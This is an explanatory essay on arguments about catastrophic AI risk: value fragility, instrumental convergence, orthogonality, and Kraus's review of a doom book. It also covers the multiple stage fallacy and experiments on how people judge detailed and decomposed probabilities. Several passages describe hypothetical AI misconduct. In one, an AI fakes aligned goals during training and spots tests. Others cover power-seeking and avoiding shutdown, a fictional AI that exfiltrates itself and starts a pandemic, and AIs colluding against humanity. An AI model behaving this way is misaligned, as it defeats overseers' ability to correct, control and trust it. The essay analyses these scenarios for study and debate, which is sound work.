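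Grace doubts that a small difference between AI and human values is enough for catastrophe. People's values differ, and probably still would after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the range of human values, a future under its control might be no worse than one under the control of other people. So an argument for catastrophe needs more than the premise that nobody can align AI perfectly. It also needs premises about how close an AI's values must be to ours and whether training gets them that close.

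The defenders' best-known answer is Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. He argues that if a description of human values were perfect except that it left out boredom, the best possible future by that description might be one wonderful moment repeated forever. Grace replies that this is like calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. An AI trained on photographs almost never generates a face without a nose. Its errors are small, and she can't think of a small error in values that would be disastrous.

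She does describe one case where the error could be large. An AI might understand that it is in training and pretend to have the goals its trainers want until it is free to pursue its own. Its real goals could then be almost anything. Zhang's point about AIs that recognise tests is relevant here, because an AI can keep up the pretence only if it can tell when people are checking it.

Cappelen and colleagues offer a more general defence. They argue that an AI wouldn't need terrible goals, because it would compete with people for scarce resources and resist their control whatever it wanted. If that is right, it matters less how far the AI's goals differ from people's. But the AI would also have to want those resources enough to destroy people for them.

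### How much power would an AI want?

The usual argument, called instrumental convergence, is that power, resources and survival help with nearly any goal, so AIs with very different goals would all seek them. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that defenders need this premise but have not established it.

Thorstad separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
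- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would probably seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future, with catastrophic results.

Several well-known defenders of instrumental convergence define it as the claim that power is useful, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization. The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, even though power is useful. Similarly, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

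Thorstad's main target is Carlsmith's six-premise argument, so a long version of an argument can hide a doubtful step too.

Defenders support the stronger claim with examples of training going wrong. Researchers rewarded one AI for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys for their own sake instead of using them to open chests. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely. But an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern.

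He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It said no and gave the right moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that a capable AI wouldn't read its instructions so crudely. A defender can reply that the answer shows that the model knows what people consider right but doesn't settle how it would act, since an AI hiding its goals would say the same thing.

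Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AIs would tend to seek power. Thorstad examines one such attempt, a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example, an AI can either shut down for good or carry on and settle in any of three other states. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, a quarter give shutdown the largest reward. In the other three-quarters, an AI that cares enough about the long run would carry on.

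One of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that AIs would go on to gather resources at others' expense.

The next step involves an imaginary Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can enter but never leave. If Dreamland replaces shutdown and has nine states, then three-quarters of the possible preference orderings favour going there. So either the danger is easy to remove, or a clever AI would treat all the dull states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it would do.

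His last objection is that we can learn little about the goals that training produces by shuffling rewards at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady trying to cross the road than to help her, but that doesn't mean it's luck that most people wouldn't harm her.

Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, not that it is false. His objections weaken the claim that catastrophe is likely more than they weaken Zhang's claim that it can happen.

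### Thinking again about a goal

A person who had grown up wanting only to make paperclips might one day wonder whether this was worthwhile. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask why a superintelligence wouldn't do the same. They discuss another two-premise argument:

1. Superintelligent AI "is a realistic prospect", and people would not be able to control it.
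2. "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals". This is the orthogonality thesis, a term from Nick Bostrom.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first it means general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goal one has. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. So even if both premises are true, a superintelligence could consider a murderous goal and give it up. The argument leaves out the premise that it wouldn't do so.

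Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent Go player. Those who warn of catastrophe expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but argues that it would judge any change by its present goal, the only standard it has. An AI that wants paperclips would switch to protecting ecosystems only if that produced more paperclips, which it usually wouldn't. So the Go player could consider the idea that some things matter more than Go, and reject it.

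Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and its paperclips unless it changed its goal, and promise to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it did. The paperclip maker would agree, because this would mean more paperclips. He also leaves open some questions about moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants, though he thinks the case for existential risk is still worth taking seriously.

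When someone asked Häggström why a paperclip-making AI couldn't see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that an AI that switched for this reason had never had paperclips as its only goal. His answer is true by definition, but it doesn't settle whether training would give an AI one fixed final goal. Grace has a similar doubt about maximisers. Müller and Cannon say that they "could well be wrong somewhere" and that the risk is worth investigating.

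The argument also has a gap between what is possible and what is likely. Cannon's summary, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, includes the step that a superintelligence "might have a goal" at odds with human existence. That fits the orthogonality thesis, which says only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the word "orthogonality" suggests something stronger. Many people take it to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, which would make alignment extremely unlikely. The possibility of bad goals is enough to conclude that there is some risk, but not that the risk is high.

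### Winning, and getting there unnoticed

The two remaining claims in the list are that the AIs would win and that nobody would fix the problem first. Kraus (2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He thinks the book settles neither claim and also leaves open how hard alignment is.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where small flaws can be disastrous. Kraus answers that analogies can mislead, and that AI systems might help solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI able to solve it alone would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI clever enough to contribute useful ideas and safe enough to work with.

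On the question of winning, Kraus points out that intelligence isn't the same as power. The book's fictional AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security could block each of these steps, and cheap AI systems could watch other AIs for signs of plotting. There might also be billions of other capable AIs that didn't want one system to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on their side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and exclude humanity. That reply depends on alignment being hard, so the answers to the two questions are linked.

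Last, Kraus asks what will happen before superhuman AI arrives. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds this implausible and expects job losses, scams and other disruptions to alarm people first. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

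Kraus also suggests that people could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity gets only one attempt. That answer assumes a sharp break between the last harmless AI and the first dangerous one, and Kraus, like Collier, finds too little support for one.

Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that outcome requires the pessimistic answer to all three of Kraus's questions, those answers must have an average probability of at least 99.8%, each conditional on the ones before. Kraus considers such confidence premature. But he also thinks it is too early for sceptics to claim they have won the argument, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

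## Can splitting a claim into many steps make it look less likely than it is?

Yudkowsky rejects the style of reasoning behind the calculation that made his 99.5% look reckless. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he describes how it can make almost any event look improbable. Someone lists several stages on the way to the event, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned like this and advises everyone else not to.

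If he is right, writing out an argument's hidden premises has a drawback. A case that looks strong in two premises might look weak in six either because the short version left out four doubtful claims or because multiplying six middling probabilities gives a low number, whatever the premises are.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. The Arbital wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame in which party leaders might try to stop him. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives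 about 1.6%.

By March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages. Using Silver's estimate of 50% for each of the other two, Trump's chance of winning the nomination was 25%. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put it at about 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

One surprising result can't show that a forecast was wrong, because 2% events sometimes happen. Silver acknowledged this, but he also wrote, "We didn't just get unlucky," in a passage that Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes, and blamed the lack of a statistical model. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, says Silver had turned "subjective odds" into percentages because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers too little data for a model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's later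 view that he should have started at 10–12%. Six stages at 69% each would have given about 11%, and lowering each stage to 50% cuts that by a factor of about seven.

The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence than the nomination because it concerns the figures for particular stages, but it isn't conclusive. Traders knew how easily Trump had passed the first four stages and which rivals had dropped out, while Silver's figures had to cover every way Trump could have passed them.

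Silver's estimate can also be checked without hindsight. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out that the other candidates also had to survive scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. If each of the 17 original candidates had a 1.6% chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, yet somebody had to win. Even if the party's leaders were unusually hostile to Trump, as Silver could argue, Trump was leading in the polls, so it is hard to see why nearly all the missing probability should go to his rivals.

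Silver's estimate also depended heavily on his choice of six stages. Peter Bruce, a statistics teacher, called the number of stages arbitrary in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*. At 50% a stage, four stages would have given Trump a 6% chance and seven a 0.8% chance.

### What passing a stage teaches

Yudkowsky's most important criticism is that people multiply unconditional probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones. He suspects that Silver imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have imagined a Trump who had already won in the early states.

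One reader illustrated the mistake with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, where each colour is equally likely. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, all the others are too, so every factor after the first is 1. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times wrongly gives about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

Trump's stages were less tightly linked than the beans, but they shared causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that in August 2015 there was a 90% chance that Trump's support was shallow, giving him a 40% chance of passing each stage, and a 10% chance that it was solid, giving him a 95% chance. His chance of passing the first stage is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 46%. Each stage he passes makes it more likely that his support is solid, so his chance of passing the next stage rises.

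| Stage | Chance of passing, given the earlier passes | Chance of getting this far | The same, if every stage stays at 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 51% | 23% | 21% |
| 3 | 61% | 14% | 9% |
| 4 | 73% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 83% | 9% | 2% |
| 6 | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Using 46% at every stage gives 1% instead of 8%. In this example, Trump's chance at the start was only 8%, but his chance of passing the last two stages after passing the first four is 0.83 × 0.89, or about 74%. A low figure in August and a high one in March can both be reasonable, and Arbital acknowledges that Silver might have been right to start low. However, the 25% for the last two stages doesn't fit this example.

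People can know that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps are true and still estimate it badly. Yudkowsky thinks that people who merely imagine a surprising success revise their beliefs much less than they would if they saw it happen. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, suggests this is because a person's estimates for different steps often come from the same general hunches. Someone who thinks that powerful incentives usually overwhelm caution will give a high probability both to companies building risky AI and to their using it recklessly, while someone who thinks otherwise will give both a low one. When the second person supposes that companies have built the risky AI, they change that one fact but keep the hunch that led them to doubt it, so their next estimate is too low.

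The post compares this to a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses each time. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even with a new and unrelated reason. Likewise, a sceptic who supposes that the first three steps towards an AI catastrophe have happened should give more credit to the people who predicted them. This reasoning has limits, because people can foresee the early steps for reasons that have little to do with the later ones. For example, correctly predicting rapid progress in AI doesn't show much insight into whether the resulting systems will seek power.

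### The pull towards the middle

Splitting a claim into more steps doesn't change its estimated probability if the reader gives each step a high enough probability to compensate. Yudkowsky complains that readers don't raise these probabilities enough. People tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a long enough list of steps can push the combined probability towards zero, even when readers supply all the numbers. Sceptics who want a low answer will also be tempted to list more steps.

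Zack Davis gives an example in a dialogue about AI risk between a pessimist, Doomimir, and the more hopeful Simplicia. Suppose the correct probability of some claim is 90%. Someone who wants it to look doubtful presents it as two dozen smaller claims that must all be true. A reader who is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, raises 0.95 to the 24th power and gets about 29%. To get 90%, the reader would have to give each step about 99.6%.

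Few people could say whether they are 95% or 99.6% sure of something, but over 24 steps that difference turns a very likely claim into an unlikely one. The reader's 95% may be a sensible estimate for each step on its own. If the whole claim is 90% likely and needs all 24 steps, each step on its own must be at least 90% likely, so 95% is plausible. It is too low only as an estimate of the typical chance of a step given that all the earlier ones are true. Avoiding extreme numbers and failing to take the earlier steps into account therefore make each other worse.

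Yudkowsky thinks readers who have studied overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this effect. To match the markets' combined 74% for Trump's last two stages, someone had to give them probabilities of something like 90% and 80%. He says those figures would have sounded arrogant without a market to point to.

When someone reposted his text on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter doubted that this happens often and worried more about people who trust flimsy models too much. But being too cautious about each step makes a reader too confident about the conclusion. A reader who never assigns more than 80% to any of ten steps can't assign more than 11% to the whole chain, and so must be at least 89% sure that some step fails. *Multiple stages of fallacy* says that its author hasn't seen good evidence for the common claim that multiplying produces low answers in practice. Laboratory studies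 of how people judge combined events are relevant to how common the mistake is.

Yudkowsky also warns that there may be several ways to reach a stage, so some of the listed steps may not be necessary. He didn't think this mattered much for Silver's forecast, but the later Arbital article notes that the sixth stage turned out to be irrelevant, because Trump collected so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention.

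### The defence of multiplying

Besides Silver's forecast, Yudkowsky gave one other example, the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work, meaning that a company would freeze him after death and somebody would later revive him. Kaufman had split this into about 30 things that could go wrong. Yudkowsky called the example "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", and Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

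He explained in a footnote to the original post that he had used conditional probabilities. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of his cryonics company are closely linked, so his figure for bankruptcy covered only futures in which society survived. He had also adjusted later steps to fit earlier ones. He thought the simulation was unlikely to be too expensive, because computers would probably be cheap by the time anyone could scan and simulate a frozen brain.

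He had left out other routes to revival because he thought they added almost nothing to the probability. He put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1%, since the chemicals that protect it during freezing are toxic. He had wanted cryonics to work, had chosen a threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if his estimate had been above it.

Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine a run of successes as vividly as if it had happened, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum developed the objection. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If it did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly all the later steps more likely too. The commenter doubted that Kaufman had managed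 the daunting task of working through such explanations for 30 steps.

He also conceded that long lists can inflate the estimated chance of failure. Someone who gives a 50% chance to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China is inconsistent, unless any war would involve both countries. Kaufman's first model had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He had corrected this in a second version, but Yudkowsky still regarded the model as a trick.

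Kaufman still thought the method was good in general. Going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. Businesses also use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers. They estimate the share of people who get through each step, such as opening a page or filling in a form, and multiply. Kaufman said this does much better than guessing the overall rate. He asked for more examples, because two cases couldn't show whether the method helps or hurts on average.

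Multiplying is easy in the website example because a business can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, so the figures are already conditional. Nobody can measure how often civilisations that build a superintelligence align it, so people have to imagine that case to estimate the probability. Forecasting tournaments fall somewhere in between. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that the best forecasters used the method all the time and that nobody there thought it inaccurate. But they later learned the outcomes of the events they predicted, which gave them a chance to notice if their figures were too low.

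Several commenters objected to the word "fallacy". One asked whether the error was to break an event into stages at all, or to make the particular mistakes that Yudkowsky listed. That commenter felt that Yudkowsky's criticism of Kaufman had pointed to the number of stages instead of giving an argument. A reply to Davis's dialogue coined the term "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the mistaken belief that the chain rule, which is a theorem, is false. According to that reply, the real errors are treating optional stages as necessary and failing to take the earlier stages into account.

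A commenter on *Multiple stages of fallacy* argued that a person who splits an outcome into six stages will almost certainly underestimate its probability. The commenter also relied on multiplying stages to make this argument, combining the person's chances of getting each stage right (90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%) into an 8% chance of getting all six right.

The commenter was criticising *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which multiplies a long series of conditional probabilities to forecast when AI will transform the economy. In a section called "Is our framework a trick?", the paper admits that small answers are "nearly guaranteed" once a reader accepts this structure. In its defence, it says that its conditional figures sometimes differ a lot from its unconditional ones, and that the same method gives much higher probabilities for later dates. The higher probabilities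 show that the method doesn't make everything look impossible, but the figures for 2043 could still be too low, since a forecaster could underestimate the links between steps at every date and still give later dates better odds.

Carlsmith, who multiplied six premises in his report, lists three similar worries. People may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, extra premises may drag the answer down, and the conclusion may be true even if some premises are false. He replies that possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes do require many things to be true. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's blanket advice. Someone who gives up multiplying still has to estimate the probability some other way, and a direct guess about a six-step outcome may leave out some of the steps.

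Bentham's Bulldog gave a similar defence for multiplying five stages in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger had assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, and argued that the next one might well hold even then. By contrast, a candidate who had got through Silver's first three stages would probably get through the rest. Harms replied that calling an estimate conditional doesn't make it conditional. Bentham's Bulldog had appealed to "the outside view on each step", meaning a general sense of how uncertain such things are. Harms argued that this is little help once someone has supposed that several particular things have gone wrong, because they should then be thinking about that particular world.

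### Lists of things that must go right

The same mistakes can exaggerate the danger. Harms illustrates this with a deliberately bad argument. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone with no particular information about 2093 might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving that year, given survival until then. Multiplying 99% over a hundred years gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

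The 2093 figure in this argument should reflect how much people would have learned about living safely alongside superintelligence after doing so for more than sixty years, but it doesn't. Cappelen and colleagues use the same structure when they argue against relying on oversight because small yearly risks add up over a long time. Their argument is sound if the yearly risk stays roughly constant, but weaker if each safe year is evidence that the safeguards work.

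Davis's dialogue makes the same charge against a more common argument for catastrophe. Doomimir says that nearly all AIs that seem aligned while they are weaker than people will want to kill people once they are stronger. If two dozen things change in between, and developers foresee and prepare for three-quarters of them, some of their solutions will still fail on the first try, and they will be unprepared for the other changes. Simplicia asks how this differs from the trick with the 24 steps. If each problem has a 95% chance of going well and the problems are independent, humanity has a 29% chance of getting through all 24. If they all depend on a single thing, such as whether the AI has really learned what people want, the chance could be as high as 95%.

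Simplicia draws a comparison with AI image generators. They exist, even though a sceptic could once have listed everything such a system would have to get right, including hands, birds, composition and colour, and concluded that nobody could solve all those problems at once. The problems weren't independent. One commenter objected that nobody solved them at once. The first image generators produced bizarre pictures, and developers improved them gradually because a bad picture does little harm. So the comparison supports Simplicia's point that separate-looking problems can have a common solution, but it doesn't show that people can find that solution without a chance to fail first.

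Learning from earlier steps can also lower an estimate. If a team of developers notices and fixes one problem, then a second, then a third, it is less likely to prevent the fourth, according to the same reply that defended the chain rule. Its record may look encouraging, but it shows a habit of finding problems only after they appear. A team that had prevented every problem while the stakes were low would give more reason for hope.

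## What do experiments show about judging brief and detailed descriptions?

Yudkowsky's warning about long lists of stages rests partly on a psychological claim, that people who estimate a chain of events one link at a time end up with too low a probability for the whole chain. Psychologists have studied how people judge stories, chains and lists since the 1970s, and their best-known results point the other way, with people often judging a detailed story more probable than it can logically be.

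### Detailed stories

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations.

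The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. The suspension happens in every future in which both events happen, so it can't be less probable than both events together.

Students at the University of British Columbia made the same error about natural disasters. One group estimated, on average, a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood.

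Tversky and Kahneman explain these results by the link between cause and effect. An invasion of Poland would be a good reason to break off relations, so a break is fairly likely given an invasion. People find that conditional probability easier to judge than the chance of both events, and it raises their estimate of the latter. When students compared "Mr F. has had one or more heart attacks" with the same statement plus "and he is over 55 years old", 58% called the longer one more probable, but only 29% did when the added detail was the age of an unrelated Mr G.

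No forecaster in Istanbul saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. A forecaster who had never thought of an invasion could reasonably raise their estimate of a suspension after reading the longer question. In that case, the group that judged the suspension alone had overlooked an important way it could happen. The experiment doesn't show whether forecasters gave the detailed description too high a probability or the brief one too low.

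Other experiments rule out this defence, because people saw both descriptions side by side. In the most famous one, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice. They then chose which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second.

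The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman reworded it as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. In case the word "probable" had confused students, the researchers also tested them with a bet that didn't use it. Students picked a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up within twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was another with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Among the students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one, which looked more like the rolls of a mostly green die.

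Expertise in a subject did little to prevent the error. When doctors ranked how likely various symptoms were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung, and in similar cases, on average 91% of them ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more. On one version of the Linda question, 82% of untrained students made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. People also make the error much less often when they estimate how many people in a group fit each description.

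Extra detail makes a story seem likelier only when it fits what people already believe or explains something. When Linda was described only as "a 31-year-old woman", almost everybody ranked the combination below each of its parts. But students who read about a suspected smuggler thought it likelier that he had "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had simply killed an employee. From several problems like this, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a motive has this effect when it is a reasonable explanation, seems fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have occurred to people unprompted.

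### Chains of likely steps

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, offered people bets on drawing marbles from bags. The bets involved no story, and anyone could calculate the chances:

- Draw one red marble from a bag that is half red. The chance is 50%.
- Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The chance is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%.
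- Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red. The chance is about 52%.

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven tries, picking the worse bet both times. Their estimates seem to start from the chance of red on one of the seven draws (90% or 10%) and move too little from there. The chances of winning differ by only about two percentage points in each pair, so these choices show the direction of the mistake better than its size.

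The finding that people overrate chains of likely events doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim that they underrate them, because the two mistakes occur in different tasks. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the chance of each draw, and the draws were independent, so they only had to combine the figures. Anyone who multiplied them would avoid the mistake. Yudkowsky's complaint is about the figures that people multiply, which they have to estimate when the event is something like alignment failing.

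The same person could overestimate a chain of steps when judging it as a whole and underestimate it when multiplying the steps. If a chain has six steps, each with a 90% chance given the earlier ones, its overall chance is 53%. Someone judging the whole chain might start from 90%, adjust too little and say 70%. If they instead gave each step a cautious 80% and multiplied, they would get 26%. The laboratory results suggest that the first mistake is common, but they provide little evidence about how common the second is.

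A catastrophe that could happen by several routes has the same form as the underrated bet, drawing at least one red in seven tries. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them happens. A person who starts from 5% and adjusts too little will end up well below that. Tversky and Kahneman drew the same lesson about planning. Scenarios make a plan's success, which follows from a sequence of likely steps, seem more probable than its failure, which can come about in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable.

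### Listing the ways something can happen

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained many such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that people see for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then

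P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A covers two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, the theory says that its support is at most the support of the two cases added together:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the cases can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make the others more prominent. If "Ana will be late" has a support of 2 and "Ana will be on time" has 6, her judged chance of being late is 2/8, or 25%. If somebody mentions a delayed train, a missed stop and a shortage of taxis, the support for lateness might rise to 4, and the judged chance to 4/10, or 40%. If somebody instead listed the ways she could still be on time, and that raised the support for being on time from 6 to 10, her judged chance of being late would fall to 2/12, or 17%.

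In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated the chances that somebody had died of heart disease, of cancer, and of some other natural cause. These estimates added up to more than the chance they gave to "natural causes", which covers the same deaths. Such gaps were smaller when people judged how many deaths had each cause instead of how probable each cause was.

Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai describe a similar result about a criminal trial in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. One group judged the chance that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another judged the chance of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", and its median estimate was higher. Presumably some people in the first group forgot that a jury can fail to agree.

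Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found an important exception in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. They compared a general description with the same description plus some examples and an "other" category. Typical examples made no difference, and unusual ones lowered the estimates. For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". The original form of support theory can't explain this. Sloman and colleagues suggested that people think about the listed examples instead of the more common ones that would otherwise have come to mind. The examples raise the estimate only if people see more evidence for them than for the ones they displace.

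The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the causes-of-death experiment, people judged each cause separately, and the researchers added up the answers. Most people overestimate even minor causes, which raises the total. Sloman's participants gave a single figure for the whole list, so poorly chosen examples could lower it.

The variety of the examples also affects people's estimates. Hadjichristidis and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,115 participants in total. Some judged how likely an Italian businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", while others read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki" in place of the first three cities. Across a dozen such events, the more varied lists got higher estimates. In the first experiment, which was small, estimates for a description without examples fell between those for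 the two kinds of list. People may think of more of Europe when the examples are varied, and only of the east when all three are eastern capitals.

People sometimes judge a claim less likely when an alternative is added to it, although an added alternative can't lower the probability. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone. Their answers look like averages, which a weak alternative brings down. Someone who adds a far-fetched "or" to a strong argument may therefore make the conclusion seem less likely.

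### Missing branches

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to list the ways a system can fail, with each type of failure on its own branch. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) also describes the experiment. Participants saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start and divided 100 failures among the branches. Some saw the full tree, which had six branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the six removed. If they had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have added all the failures that belonged there to "all other problems".

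| Participants | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| College students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students with the first pruned tree moved only about a sixth of the missing failures to "other". They divided most of the rest among the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Slovic and colleagues write that the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. But in the researchers' data, the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing failures to "other", noticeably more than the students did. Only 29 mechanics took part, though, and two-fifths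 is still a poor result for professionals.

A second study repeated the finding and also showed that people who saw a pruned tree thought it less likely overall that a car would fail to start. Leaving out some of the ways something can happen therefore makes the whole event seem less likely, as support theory predicts.

Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable. Students were told that the tree showed the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, so those who knew little about cars could infer that anything left out was minor. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also found that people move too little probability to "other". They tested three explanations: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that the branches are ambiguous, and that people find the tree credible. The last would be a sensible reason to trust a repair manual, but a worse reason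 to trust a list of AI risks or safeguards drawn up by somebody who wants to persuade you.

### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

People who recommend decomposition assume that we judge the parts of a question better than the whole, and that arithmetic combines the parts better than intuition does. Bar-Hillel's betting experiments support the second assumption, at least when the chance of each step is known.

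The claim about parts is less secure. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people rated a branch of the fault tree as more important when they saw it split into two. So two analysts who divide the same failures differently will get different answers, and neither division is the natural one. Kaufman had this problem with the "other" categories in his cryonics model.

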